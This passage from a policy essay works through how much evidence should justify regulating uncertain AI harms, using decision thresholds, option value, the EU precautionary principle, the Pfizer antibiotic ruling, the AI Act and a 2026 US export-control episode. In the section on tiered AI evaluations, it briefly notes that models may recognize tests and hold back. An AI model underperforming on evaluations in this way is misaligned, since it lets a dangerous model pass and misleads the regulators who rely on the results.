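| 30% power | 30% | 24% | 72% |
| 90% power | 30% | 4% | 89% |

A weak study can therefore provide strong evidence if it finds harm but very little if it does not. Several weak studies are better than one. Five independent null results at 30% power would bring the estimate down to about 9%, but if all five used the same insensitive survey question, they would tend to miss the same harm. Hill made a related point when he said he put more weight on similar results "reached in quite different ways."

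Power also depends on the size of the harm. A study that would almost certainly detect a 20% fall in illustrators' income might have little chance of detecting a 3% fall, so its null result would be good evidence against the large harm but not the small one. A study in the first year may have almost no power to detect a harm that builds up slowly.

People say "there is no evidence of harm" whether nobody has looked, a weak study has found nothing, or a powerful study has found nothing. If nobody has looked, our estimate should stay at 30%. A weak study should hardly change it, and only a powerful one should reassure us. People also use the phrase when there is no outcome evidence but laboratory studies support part of the mechanism. Hill complained that researchers "far too often" deduced that there was no difference from the lack of a significant one.

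IARC avoids the problem by using two terms. It calls evidence "inadequate" when studies are missing, poor or inconclusive. To report "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity" in humans, it requires several high-quality studies that cover the full range of human exposure, agree with one another and have a small margin of error. Even then, the finding applies only to the cancers, populations and lengths of time they studied. A company or official who says that an AI product shows no evidence of harm could meet a similar standard by stating what researchers looked for, how long they looked, and how small an effect they could have detected.

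### A checklist for an AI harm mechanism

Anyone assessing a proposed mechanism can write out its steps and ask these questions about them. The example here is the trainees who rely on chatbots.

- Which steps have researchers observed in ordinary life? Usage records might show that trainees hand over the hard parts of their work. As in CAST, good evidence for the first step does not establish the last one.
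- Which steps do people infer from laboratory studies? Volunteers who learn less in an hour-long experiment may not learn less over a year of training. Williamson notes that IARC gives the most weight to studies of exposed people, then to human cells, and then to other mammals. By the same logic, a good study of real trainees should outweigh an equally good experiment on volunteers.
- Which steps has nobody studied? These are often the later ones, such as whether clients get worse service, and a confident estimate for them is a guess.
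- Which offsetting responses does the argument leave out? Employers could test trainees without a chatbot, and trainees could practise more on their own. It is reasonable to count on such a response only if the people who would have to make it can see the problem and have a reason to fix it. An employer who expects every trainee to have a chatbot for the rest of their career may have neither.

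## How can the amount of evidence needed be calculated?

Bradford Hill wanted more evidence before doctors restricted cigarettes than before they restricted a drug for morning sickness, but he gave no numbers. A calculation that doctors and economists use can supply them by comparing the losses from acting with the harm that acting would prevent. The result is an evidence threshold, the probability above which a rule does more good than harm on average.

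### The basic threshold

Suppose a rule would cost C whether or not a harm is real. If the harm is real it will do damage H, and the rule would avert a share e of that damage. If the probability that the harm is real is p, the rule's expected benefit is p × e × H. The rule is worth adopting when this is more than C, which means when

p > C / (eH)

The bill that would require news outlets to label AI-generated images can serve as an example, using invented figures for a ten-year period. Labelling costs $40 million. If unlabelled images make people distrust genuine photographs, the damage is $500 million, and labels would avert 40% of it, or $200 million. The threshold is therefore 40/200, or 20%.

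Comparing the losses from the two possible errors gives the same answer. A legislature wastes 40 if it labels images when there is no harm, and misses a net gain of 160 if it does nothing when the harm is real. The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of both, 40/(40 + 160), or 20%.

Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) divide the harm a treatment does by its effectiveness times the severity of the disease, which is equivalent to C/(eH). They then multiply the result by a weight for how much the patient minds the treatment's harms compared with the disease's.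 A legislature that minded a dollar of regulatory cost twice as much as a dollar of lost trust would need a probability of 40% to require labels.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same uncertainty twice. In the labelling example, H must be the damage if the harm is real. If an analyst reduces H because the harm might not exist and then multiplies by p, the rule will look worse than it is.

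The share e is easy to overlook. If labels averted only 10% of the damage, the threshold would be 80%, and if they averted less than 8%, even certainty about the harm would not justify them. (Break-even analysis, which US agencies use, rearranges the same formula to ask how large an unmeasured benefit would have to be.)

A stricter rule usually needs more evidence. Suppose a ban on AI-generated news images would cost 200 and avert 400 in damage, 80% of the total. The ban is better than no rule if the harm is more than 50% likely. But the legislature could also choose the label, which costs 40 and averts 200. The ban therefore costs an extra 160 to avert an extra 200, so it is better than the label only if the harm is more than 80% likely. At 60%, the label has an expected net benefit of 80 and the ban only 40, so showing that the ban would do more good than harm is not enough to justify it.

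### When to study first

A legislature can also pay for research before it decides. Suppose a study costs 5, takes a year and shows conclusively whether the harm is real. If it is, the legislature adopts the labelling rule a year late. Over the nine remaining years the rule averts 180 and costs 36, a net gain of 144. If the harm is not real, the legislature has lost only the price of the study. So the choices are worth:

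- acting now: 200p − 40
- studying first: 144p − 5
- doing nothing: 0

A harm with a probability below about 3.5% is too unlikely to be worth studying. Between 3.5% and 62.5%, the legislature should study the harm first. Above 62.5%, it should act at once, because the expected harm from a year without labels would outweigh the risk of a pointless rule. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived the same three zones for doctors, who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat immediately.

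The value of information is how much doing a study first is expected to improve a decision. At 30%, acting now is worth 20 and studying first is worth 38.2, so the study improves the expected result by 18.2 after its cost is subtracted. The improvement is greatest at 20%, where, without the study, the legislature would have no reason to prefer acting to doing nothing.

A study is useful only if it could change the decision. If the probability of harm starts at 30%, a null result from the previous section's weak study, which had 30% power, would lower it only to 24%. That is still above the 20% threshold, so the legislature would adopt the rule whatever the study found. Spending 5 and a year on the study would only reduce the value of its plan from 20 to 13. With 90% power, a null result would lower the probability to about 4%, and the legislature would drop the rule. Studying first would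 then be worth about 33.

This calculation assumes that the harm builds up evenly over ten years. Trust might instead fall quickly and not recover. Suppose a year's delay halves the harm that labels can avert. The late rule then averts 100 and still costs 36, so studying first is worth 64p − 5. Studying first is better than doing nothing when p is above about 8%, and acting at once is better than studying first when p is above about 26%.

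| Probability of harm | Act now | Study first, even damage | Study first, fast damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −36 | −2.1 | −3.7 |
| 10% | −20 | 9.4 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 0 | 23.8 | 7.8 |
| 30% | 20 | 38.2 | 14.2 |
| 70% | 100 | 95.8 | 39.8 |

Two legislators can therefore agree that the harm is 30% likely, and agree about what labels would cost and achieve, but still disagree about waiting because they expect the damage to happen at different speeds. They may also disagree about whether the study will settle the question. Casper and colleagues argue that insisting on evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to gather. A year spent waiting for an inconclusive study is worth much less than these figures suggest.

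### Irreversibility and option value

Delay is so harmful in the fast version because some of the damage is permanent. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, explain how irreversibility should affect a decision. They show that a planner who simply compares average costs and benefits will too often approve projects that destroy something for good, such as Henry's example of a ring road through the public forests around Paris. A planner who leaves the forest standing can still clear it later, after learning more about its value, but nobody can undo the clearing. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value," or sometimes "quasi-option value."

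The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a planner deciding whether to keep or clear a forest. Keeping it is worth 320 if the forest turns out to be very valuable and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary, while clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. With even odds, a permanent promise to keep the forest is worth 190 on average, while waiting to find out and then choosing is worth 230. The extra 40 comes entirely from what the planner learns, so there is no reason to wait if nobody will learn anything.

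Option value can favour regulating early when a harm would be permanent, or late when a rule would be hard to reverse. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) works through a policy that costs $2 billion and prevents pollution damage worth $2.5 billion on average, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits favours adopting it now. But in ten years people will learn whether each ton of pollution does half as much damage as they thought or one and a half times as much. If the government can never recover the $2 billion, waiting is better by $87 million. If it could recover 90% of the money by reversing the policy, acting now is better by $98 million. Acting now is also better, by $162 million, if the money is unrecoverable but the pollution takes twice as long to clear.

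Economists disagree about which kind of irreversibility usually matters more. Earlier work found that sunk costs and political inflexibility often matter more than irreversible environmental damage, and Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, re-examines that result for damage that begins at an avoidable tipping point. For climate change, however, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that the permanence of the damage typically outweighs the benefit of waiting in realistic models. There is no reason to expect one answer for all AI harms. For example, a newsroom could stop labelling images in an afternoon, but an illustration business that closed because of a ban might never reopen.

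A rule that is easy to repeal needs less evidence. Suppose the legislature requires labels now, runs the study during the first year, and repeals the rule if the study finds no harm. If the costs are spread evenly, a repealed rule wastes only 4 on labels, plus 5 on the study. The plan is worth 164p − 9. If the damage is spread evenly, the plan beats studying first when p is above 20%, and it beats a permanent rule when p is below about 86%. If the damage happens fast, the plan is the best choice when p is between about 5.5% and 86%.

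These figures assume that the study can still detect the harm once labels are in use, and that the legislature will actually repeal the rule. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies option value to firms adopting AI, similarly argues that deciding in steps creates a real option only if the firm has a credible right to change course later. Upfront costs also matter. If outlets had to spend half of the 40 on software and training in the first month, the temporary rule would beat studying first only above 55%, even if the damage were spread evenly.

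Calling a harm irreversible gives little information by itself. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that any loss is irreversible in the sense that nobody can go back in time. Someone who wants labels immediately should say how much of the lost trust would not return if the rule came a year later.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives strange results when the proposed harm is enormous. If an unlabelled AI image might start a war that does a trillion dollars of damage, and labels would avert 40% of that damage, the threshold for the same labelling rule falls to one in 10,000. Few people could say whether the true probability is above or below that. An opponent could also argue that a label wrongly attached to a genuine photograph might start the war. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024),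 Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

Ignoring every improbable disaster would be a mistake, because a small probability is usable when someone can explain how it was estimated. Narayanan and Kapoor accept, for example, that scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate.

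A single probability also does not show how much evidence is behind it. An estimate of 25% may summarize dozens of studies or be somebody's first guess. Both lead to the same decision if the legislature has to choose today. But one good study could change the guess a lot and would probably change the other estimate very little, so research is more useful when the estimate is a guess.

The formula adds up costs regardless of who bears them. A labelling duty that costs a national newspaper almost nothing might take a large share of a small local outlet's budget, while the benefit of greater trust goes to everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this problem about openly released AI models, where restrictions would require particular people and companies to make a sacrifice because of a speculative risk to everybody. An analyst can give extra weight to costs borne by those least able to pay, but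 choosing the weight is a moral judgement.

Rights are even harder to include in the calculation. The 40 in the example covers things like staff time, but a law that tells a publisher what to print next to a picture may also infringe freedom of speech. Many people would deny that this harm can be measured in money.

### Deciding without probabilities

Some decision theorists think that officials should not use a probability when experts cannot agree on one, or even on how to estimate it, a situation they call deep uncertainty. Under one alternative, the maximin rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, officials choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In another, robust decision-making, analysts test each option in many plausible futures and look for an option that does acceptably well in most of them, even if it is the best in none. They often measure an option's performance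 by its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best option for that future.

The table adds up the cost of each rule and the damage that it fails to prevent.

| Choice | Loss if the harm is real | Loss if it is not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 500 | 0 | 200 |
| Label | 340 | 40 | 40 |
| Ban | 300 | 200 | 200 |

Under maximin the legislature would choose the ban, because its worst outcome is a loss of 300. The usual objection to maximin is that the legislature would choose the ban even if everyone thought the harm was only 1% likely. The choice also depends on which outcomes people think of. If someone thinks of a way for either the ban or the label to cause a loss of 600, the legislature would choose to have no rule under maximin. Sunstein (2003) makes the related objection that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option,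 including inaction, because they forbid creating risks and every option creates some.

Robust decision-making looks more sensible here, because the label's largest regret is only 40. But the result depends on which futures the analysts include. If they added one in which the harm is real and readers ignore the labels, the label would lead to a loss of 540, compared with 300 for the ban. The label's largest regret would rise to 240, making it the worst of the three choices. To decide whether to include that future, the analysts must judge whether it is likely enough to take seriously, so the method still depends on a judgement about probability, but no one has to state or defend it.

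Narayanan and Kapoor favour something like robustness, without the formal method. They want policies that make sense across a range of estimates of AI risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader of their essay asked whether policies should also do some good if the risk is high. The question is fair, because a measure that is harmless when the risk is low may be far too weak if the risk is high.

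### Are probability estimates of AI harms good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risk of an AI catastrophe can't be estimated from past data, because none exist, or calculated from a theory, as the risk from asteroids can. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more. The median for experts in forecasting was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds after months of discussion. If a rule required a risk of at least 1%, the AI experts' median would justify it and the forecasting experts' median would not.

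Forecasters' track records do not help much with such rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. With a standard scoring method, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she was worse than a forecaster without this flaw.

The blogger titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* why existing data could also mislead in the other direction. Extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably suggest a very low risk of extinction, but that trend would describe current systems, and people are worried about future ones.

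Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that putting probabilities on unique or rare events is useful in general and can be for policy. She works at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and so has a professional interest in the question. The best argument on her side is that a legislature cannot avoid the estimate, since rejecting a rule with a threshold of 20% means betting that the probability is lower. The reader who asked about policies for a high risk also pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase that risk.

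Their argument is strong for extinction but much weaker for harms like lost trust or lost commissions. They acknowledge that AI's economic effects are more achievable to forecast, because such events are not unique and forecasters can build up a record. For example, researchers can ask forecasters how many people will believe a given set of genuine photographs in 2028, then run the survey that year. It is harder to check whether AI caused the change. A forecaster may have an excellent record of predicting trust but no record of predicting how much of the change is due to AI, and the formula requires both.

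Forecasters must also be asked for the probability that the harm is real if there is no rule, which is what p means in the formula. A forecaster who expects legislatures to require labels, or news outlets to adopt them voluntarily, may give a low probability that trust will fall. Citing that low number as a reason not to require labels would be a mistake.

An estimate of the probability of harm only needs to be precise enough to show which side of a threshold it falls on. Suppose credible estimates of the probability that unlabelled images cause harm range from 5% to 60%, and the choice is between acting, studying and doing nothing. If the damage accumulates evenly over time, everyone in that range should prefer to study first. If the damage comes fast, someone at 5% should do nothing, someone at 15% should study, and someone at 60% should act at once. The legislature might therefore learn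 more by finding out how quickly trust falls than by asking for more probability estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a government should not limit people's freedom because of a number it cannot explain to them. This is a good reason to publish the whole calculation, including the case for each figure. Someone who thinks labels would avert 10% of the damage instead of 40% can then cite the study that persuaded them, and everyone can see that the threshold would rise from 20% to 80%.

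## What does precautionary regulation require?

The precautionary principle holds that scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is not by itself a reason to postpone protection. It appeals to people who want to act before anyone can confidently estimate a harm's probability. The principle is part of European Union (EU) law, so regulators and judges there have had to decide how much evidence it requires. They let governments act on evidence well short of proof, but not on a guess.

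### Weak and strong versions

In 1992, governments at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro adopted the best-known weak version of the precautionary principle. They agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures.

The weak version of the precautionary principle rules out only one argument for inaction, that the science is not yet certain. In the formula p > C/(eH), this means the threshold for p can be below 100%, which hardly anyone disputes. Even Newsom, when he vetoed SB 1047, agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe. The weak version does not say how probable a harm must be, and its condition that measures be cost-effective still allows many rules to be rejected.

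The strong version of the precautionary principle requires anyone who wants to do something new to show first that it is safe. This shifts the burden of proof, so doubt leads to a restriction. The EU does this for medicines, pesticides and food additives, which companies may not sell until they have done the scientific work. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of EU policy, consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger of most other products.

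The strong version of precautionary regulation, which requires makers to prove their products are safe, is workable for a drug because its maker can run a trial and count the patients who fall ill. No trial could show that an image generator will not reduce trust in photographs over the next ten years, so requiring proof of safety for such a product would be close to banning it.

Some versions fall in between. In 1990, ministers from countries around the North Sea promised to act against certain pollutants even if scientists had no evidence that emissions were causing damage. The promise applied only to substances that were persistent, toxic and liable to build up in living things. The ministers didn't require evidence of damage from the emissions because they already knew a lot about what such substances can do.

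### The European Commission's procedure

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how the Commission intends to use the principle. Officials first identify a possible harmful effect. Scientists then evaluate the evidence as completely as they can, asking what the hazard is, how its effects vary with the dose, how much people are exposed to it, and how likely and severe the resulting harm would be. They should state their uncertainty at each stage. Precaution becomes relevant only if, after this evaluation, they still cannot determine the risk with enough certainty.

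Politicians then decide whether to act. The Commission considers this their job because science cannot settle how much risk a society should accept. They should not justify inaction by a lack of proof of cause and effect, and they should take account of the views of a credible minority of scientists. But they may still decide to do nothing. A research programme or a public warning also counts as a precautionary response.

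If they choose a binding measure, the Commission sets six conditions:

- It should be proportional to the level of protection they have chosen, without aiming at zero risk.
- It should not treat comparable situations differently.
- It should be consistent with measures in similar areas where the science is complete.
- They should examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, including effects that have no price.
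- They should review it as the science develops.
- It should be possible to assign someone responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

The last two conditions matter most for harms that are hard to measure. A precautionary measure is provisional, but it has no fixed end date and lasts until scientists learn more. If nobody does the research, it could last forever. World trade rules on food safety address this by requiring a government that acts on insufficient evidence to look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. The European Commission adds, in explaining those rules, that tight budgets and political priorities should not excuse long delays.

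The Commission wrote this for dangers to the environment and to human, animal and plant health. Its four-part evaluation suits a chemical, which has a dose and a list of symptoms. Applying it to AI's effects on trust in the news or illustrators' incomes would require deciding what counts as exposure and what counts as damage. The Commission also warns that scientists who fill each gap in the data with a worst-case assumption will overstate the real risk. People also overstate risk when they forget that every step in a long chain of events might fail.

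### The Pfizer judgment

The most useful test of the principle is a case about antibiotics in animal feed. In December 1998 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, withdrew its authorization for four antibiotics that farmers used to make animals grow faster. The Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to these drugs and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, so that doctors could no longer rely on related medicines. Pfizer, the only producer of one of the four drugs, virginiamycin, sued over the decision.

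*The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) describes the incomplete evidence against the antibiotic virginiamycin. The case began with a Danish veterinary laboratory, whose scientists acknowledged that there was no acute threat in Denmark, where doctors did not yet use that family of antibiotics. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. The committee wanted figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted a live-rat experiment as evidence of transfer, but the committee replied that the experiment added nothing new.

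On September 11, 2002, the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban anyway. The judges cited three studies that supported a link between virginiamycin in feed and resistance in humans. Doctors had observed antibiotic resistance worldwide, and it was virtually irreversible once it developed. The Council did not have to wait for the harm to appear, since the purpose of the precautionary principle was to prevent it.

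The judges also held that a preventive measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" that nobody has scientifically verified. Without this limit, a government could ban almost anything, because no company can prove that its product will never do harm.

A hypothesized AI harm can pass this test, but not if the only support for it is a plausible story. Nobody had established how much antibiotic resistance passed from animals to people, or that Danish patients were worse off, but scientists had studied the steps in between. How quickly the damage could be reversed also affected how the judges regarded the gaps in the evidence, much as it affects the value of waiting for a study.

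The judgment is less demanding in another respect, because the judges asked only whether the Council had made a manifest error and declined to choose between competing scientific opinions. The Council could depart from its committee's advice if it gave reasons of a comparable scientific standard. In a parallel case brought by Alpharma, which made another of the four antibiotics, the judges accepted a ban even though the Commission had not consulted the committee about that drug, because it could rely on opinions about similar drugs and on reports from other reputable bodies. Segnana thinks this approach is right, since scientists have no mandate to decide which risks a society should accept. But the judgment therefore shows only the least evidence a court will accept, and a careful legislature might still want more.

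### Proportionality and AI testing

Proportionality is a separate requirement for all EU measures, precautionary or not. A measure must be suitable, meaning it contributes to a legitimate aim; necessary, meaning no less restrictive measure would work equally well; and balanced, meaning its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

These tests are hard to apply to AI because people disagree about how well any measure works. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) tried to apply them to one kind of measure, the evaluations that EU law requires developers of the most advanced AI models to run. Several of the 22 researchers work at the European AI Office, which enforces that requirement, although they wrote in a personal capacity.

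They count the information a test provides as its benefit. A suitable test resembles real conditions, can detect meaningful differences between models, concerns the risk in question and follows sound measurement practice. A test is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of a model. To weigh the benefit against the burden, a regulator considers how risky the model seems, how certain that assessment is, and how much the developer can afford.

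Mougan and colleagues recommend testing in tiers. A developer starts with a quick test, such as multiple-choice questions. If the model clearly fails, it is unlikely to succeed at the real task, and testing can stop. If the model does well or the result is unclear, the developer moves on to longer and more realistic tests until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate. They argue that this reconciles proportionality with precaution, because uncertainty leads to more testing, while an obviously harmless model avoids most of the burden.

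Their example is a criminal who uses AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | What the result shows | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit artificial flaws after being shown the relevant code | Failure is informative, success only a weak sign of danger | Lowest |
| BountyBench | Work through a wider range of tasks under conditions closer to an expert's | Where in an attack the model fails | Higher, with several systems to set up |
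| CyberGym | Find and exploit a larger and more varied set of flaws | The most statistically reliable result of the three | Apparently highest |

All three can be necessary, because each gives some information that the other two can't provide with less burden. A regulator might therefore require the first and move to the others if there are signs of higher risk.

This is a sensible way to gather information, because a null result is reassuring when a test would very probably have found something. It works less well if a model recognizes a test and holds back, since an easy test would then clear a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognize tests. Mougan and colleagues also give no figure for how much information is enough. They conclude that the final choice needs a "scientifically grounded normative judgment," so two regulators could apply their method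 correctly and still require different tests.

### Thresholds in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its own evidence thresholds. It bans a few practices outright, such as emotion recognition in workplaces, but most of its stricter rules govern conduct in "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to the high-risk list if it falls within an area already covered and threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as a use already listed.

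The Commission does not need proof that the new use has hurt anyone. It must consider whether the use has already done harm or raised significant concerns, and under the Act, "reports or documented allegations" submitted to national authorities can show this. The Commission must also consider how many people the use could affect, whether they can avoid it, how reversible the outcome is, and how much good the system does.

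Allegations are weak evidence of how common a harm is, and a well-organized campaign could produce many of them. But allegations are only one factor, and a listed use remains legal if the developer manages its risks and keeps records, so a fairly low threshold is suitable. A bigger obstacle for some hypothesized harms is that only uses in existing areas can be listed. Illustrators could document thousands of lost commissions, and image generation would still be ineligible because commercial art is not one of those areas.

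For general-purpose models, the Act refers to systemic risk. Such a risk is specific to the most capable models and can spread widely through the products built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, rights or society as a whole. The harm therefore need not have happened yet.

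In practice, the first criterion is computing power. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence. This is a limited version of the strong principle, because a developer that loses the argument must test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but doesn't have to take it off the market. Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that size is a poor guide to danger, can also be made against this presumption.

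The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, refers to both proportionality and the precautionary principle in the introduction to its safety and security chapter, as Mougan and colleagues note. Signatories recognize that precaution is particularly important where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, and they agree to consider how quickly people are adopting models and how quickly the models are improving. This is close to the trajectory analysis Newsom wanted, but here it helps developers identify risks and is not a condition for having a law.

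The EU has also delayed some of these rules. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It postpones the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to as late as August 2028. The Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late and some countries were late in appointing authorities to enforce the rules. It did not argue that high-risk AI had turned out to be safer than legislators thought.

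Those grounds affect the cost of a rule, C in the formula, not the probability of harm. A company that has to comply without standards may spend a lot on the wrong things. But the postponed duties include keeping logs, monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents, so the delay also postpones some of the evidence that could show whether the rules are worth having.

### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

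The US government took a much more drastic precaution in 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that stated it did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

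The public learned the government's reasons mainly from the press. Fortune (2026) reported fears that people could get around the models' safeguards. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed the company's response to problems with its release. These explanations identify a mechanism for harm, but they do not show how easily someone could defeat the safeguards or how much more damage an attacker could do with these models than with others.

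On June 26, the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. It then lifted the controls, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1. According to the German broadcaster DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

US law does not require the EU's proportionality test here, but applying it shows what evidence is missing. Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that the order was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. If he is right about those capabilities, it is doubtful that the order could achieve its aim. The later agreement on safeguards suggests that a less restrictive measure was possible, although Anthropic might not have agreed to safeguards as quickly without the shutdown.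 Whether the burden was excessive depends on how likely a serious attack was in those 19 days, and outsiders have little basis for estimating that.

Acting first and reviewing soon afterwards can be reasonable when harm may come quickly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is very critical of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It argues that Congress should allow temporary restrictions on models but require disclosure and give companies access to the courts. The antibiotic ban had both safeguards. Pfizer could read the studies and dispute them in court, which is why people can still argue about whether the Council was right.

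The government has disclosed little about its later policy either. In August it finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release, but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for information about it and reached an agreement with the government in September. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had then declined to hand over key documents. Some details of how to attack a model should stay secret, but that does not obviously justify withholding the criteria for deciding which models need testing.

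### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version of the principle but considers it almost trivial. He argues that the strong version forbids every option. Strict drug approval rules, for example, protect patients from dangerous medicines but also delay medicines that would save lives. If uncertainty about a harm is enough reason to forbid something, the principle forbids both the drug and the delay. Sunstein argues that people think the principle gives them an answer only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

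The philosopher Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that this treats the principle as if it had no content until someone applies it. In his account, any usable version has to specify how serious a harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution should follow. He adds two conditions. The precaution must be consistent, meaning that the version that recommends it must not also count against it by the same standards of harm and evidence. Among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer the less costly one.

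On this view, a ban on an antibiotic in feed is not self-defeating just because someone can imagine it doing harm. Pfizer would have needed evidence that the ban would cause equally serious harm, and that evidence would have had to be as good as the evidence of resistance. If both sides had such evidence, the version of the principle in use would recommend neither option. Steel would then look for another precaution or another version, since he thinks uncertainty should not prevent a decision.

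Steel's reply answers the claim that precaution always contradicts itself, but only if the evidence standard is high enough to exclude most imagined harms. It therefore supports the limit in the Pfizer judgment more than it supports the strong version of the principle. Under Steel's reply, a legislator who wants a certain rule could also adjust the standard by choosing the version of the principle that recommends that rule, unless the legislature has settled on a standard beforehand.

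### The labelling bill as a precaution

A legislature that followed the Commission's procedure would first ask what researchers have found about the harm the labelling bill is meant to prevent. If supporters can only argue that fake images might make people doubt real ones, the risk is still conjecture, and the right precaution is to pay for a study. The risk would no longer be conjecture if good experiments showed that seeing unlabelled AI images made people less willing to believe genuine photographs, even if nobody knew how large the effect was among ordinary readers.

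The legislature would then have to check that labels are suitable. If readers ignore them, the bill fails this test, however serious the danger. The legislature should also apply Steel's consistency condition, because labels could lead readers to assume that every unlabelled picture is real. If the evidence for this effect is as good as the evidence for the original harm, precaution does not favour requiring labels.

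The necessity test does not exclude a ban on AI-generated news images just because labels are milder, since labels are also less effective. The ban can be excluded only by weighing its expected benefit against its cost. With the earlier figures, the benefit exceeds the cost whenever the harm is more than 50% likely. The ban therefore passes at 60%, even though labels have twice the expected net benefit.

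Proportionality can therefore permit a rule that is not the best one available. The result also depends on the level of protection the legislature chooses. If averting 40% of the damage is enough, labels achieve that and the ban is unnecessary. If the legislature insists on averting 80%, only the ban is enough, and the remaining question is whether that much protection justifies the burden the ban imposes.

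A label adopted as a precaution should come with a review date and a plan for the missing research. News outlets could supply some of the evidence by showing randomly chosen readers different labels and publishing the results. Under the strong version of the precautionary principle, an outlet that wanted to print an unlabelled image would first have to prove that such images do not erode trust. Few outlets could afford the research, and trust in the news changes for so many other reasons that even an honest attempt would probably be inconclusive.

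## What does cost-benefit regulation require?

Cost-benefit regulation puts the burden of proof on the government. Before an agency adopts a rule, it must estimate the rule's benefits and costs and explain why the benefits justify the costs. US presidents have required this analysis since 1981. The analysis can include a harm that nobody has measured, but agencies often handle such harms badly, either by ignoring them or by basing the decision on them without explanation.

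### How US agencies justify rules

Ronald Reagan's 1981 order told agencies to regulate only if the benefits of a rule outweighed its costs, as Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) recall in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*. Bill Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in force. It requires benefits to "justify" costs, a slightly looser test, and tells agencies to consider effects that are hard to quantify. Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that agencies must assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations, and that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees the process. A rule is generally major if it affects the economy by at least $100 million a year. These requirements apply to agencies, so a legislature may pass a law without this analysis.

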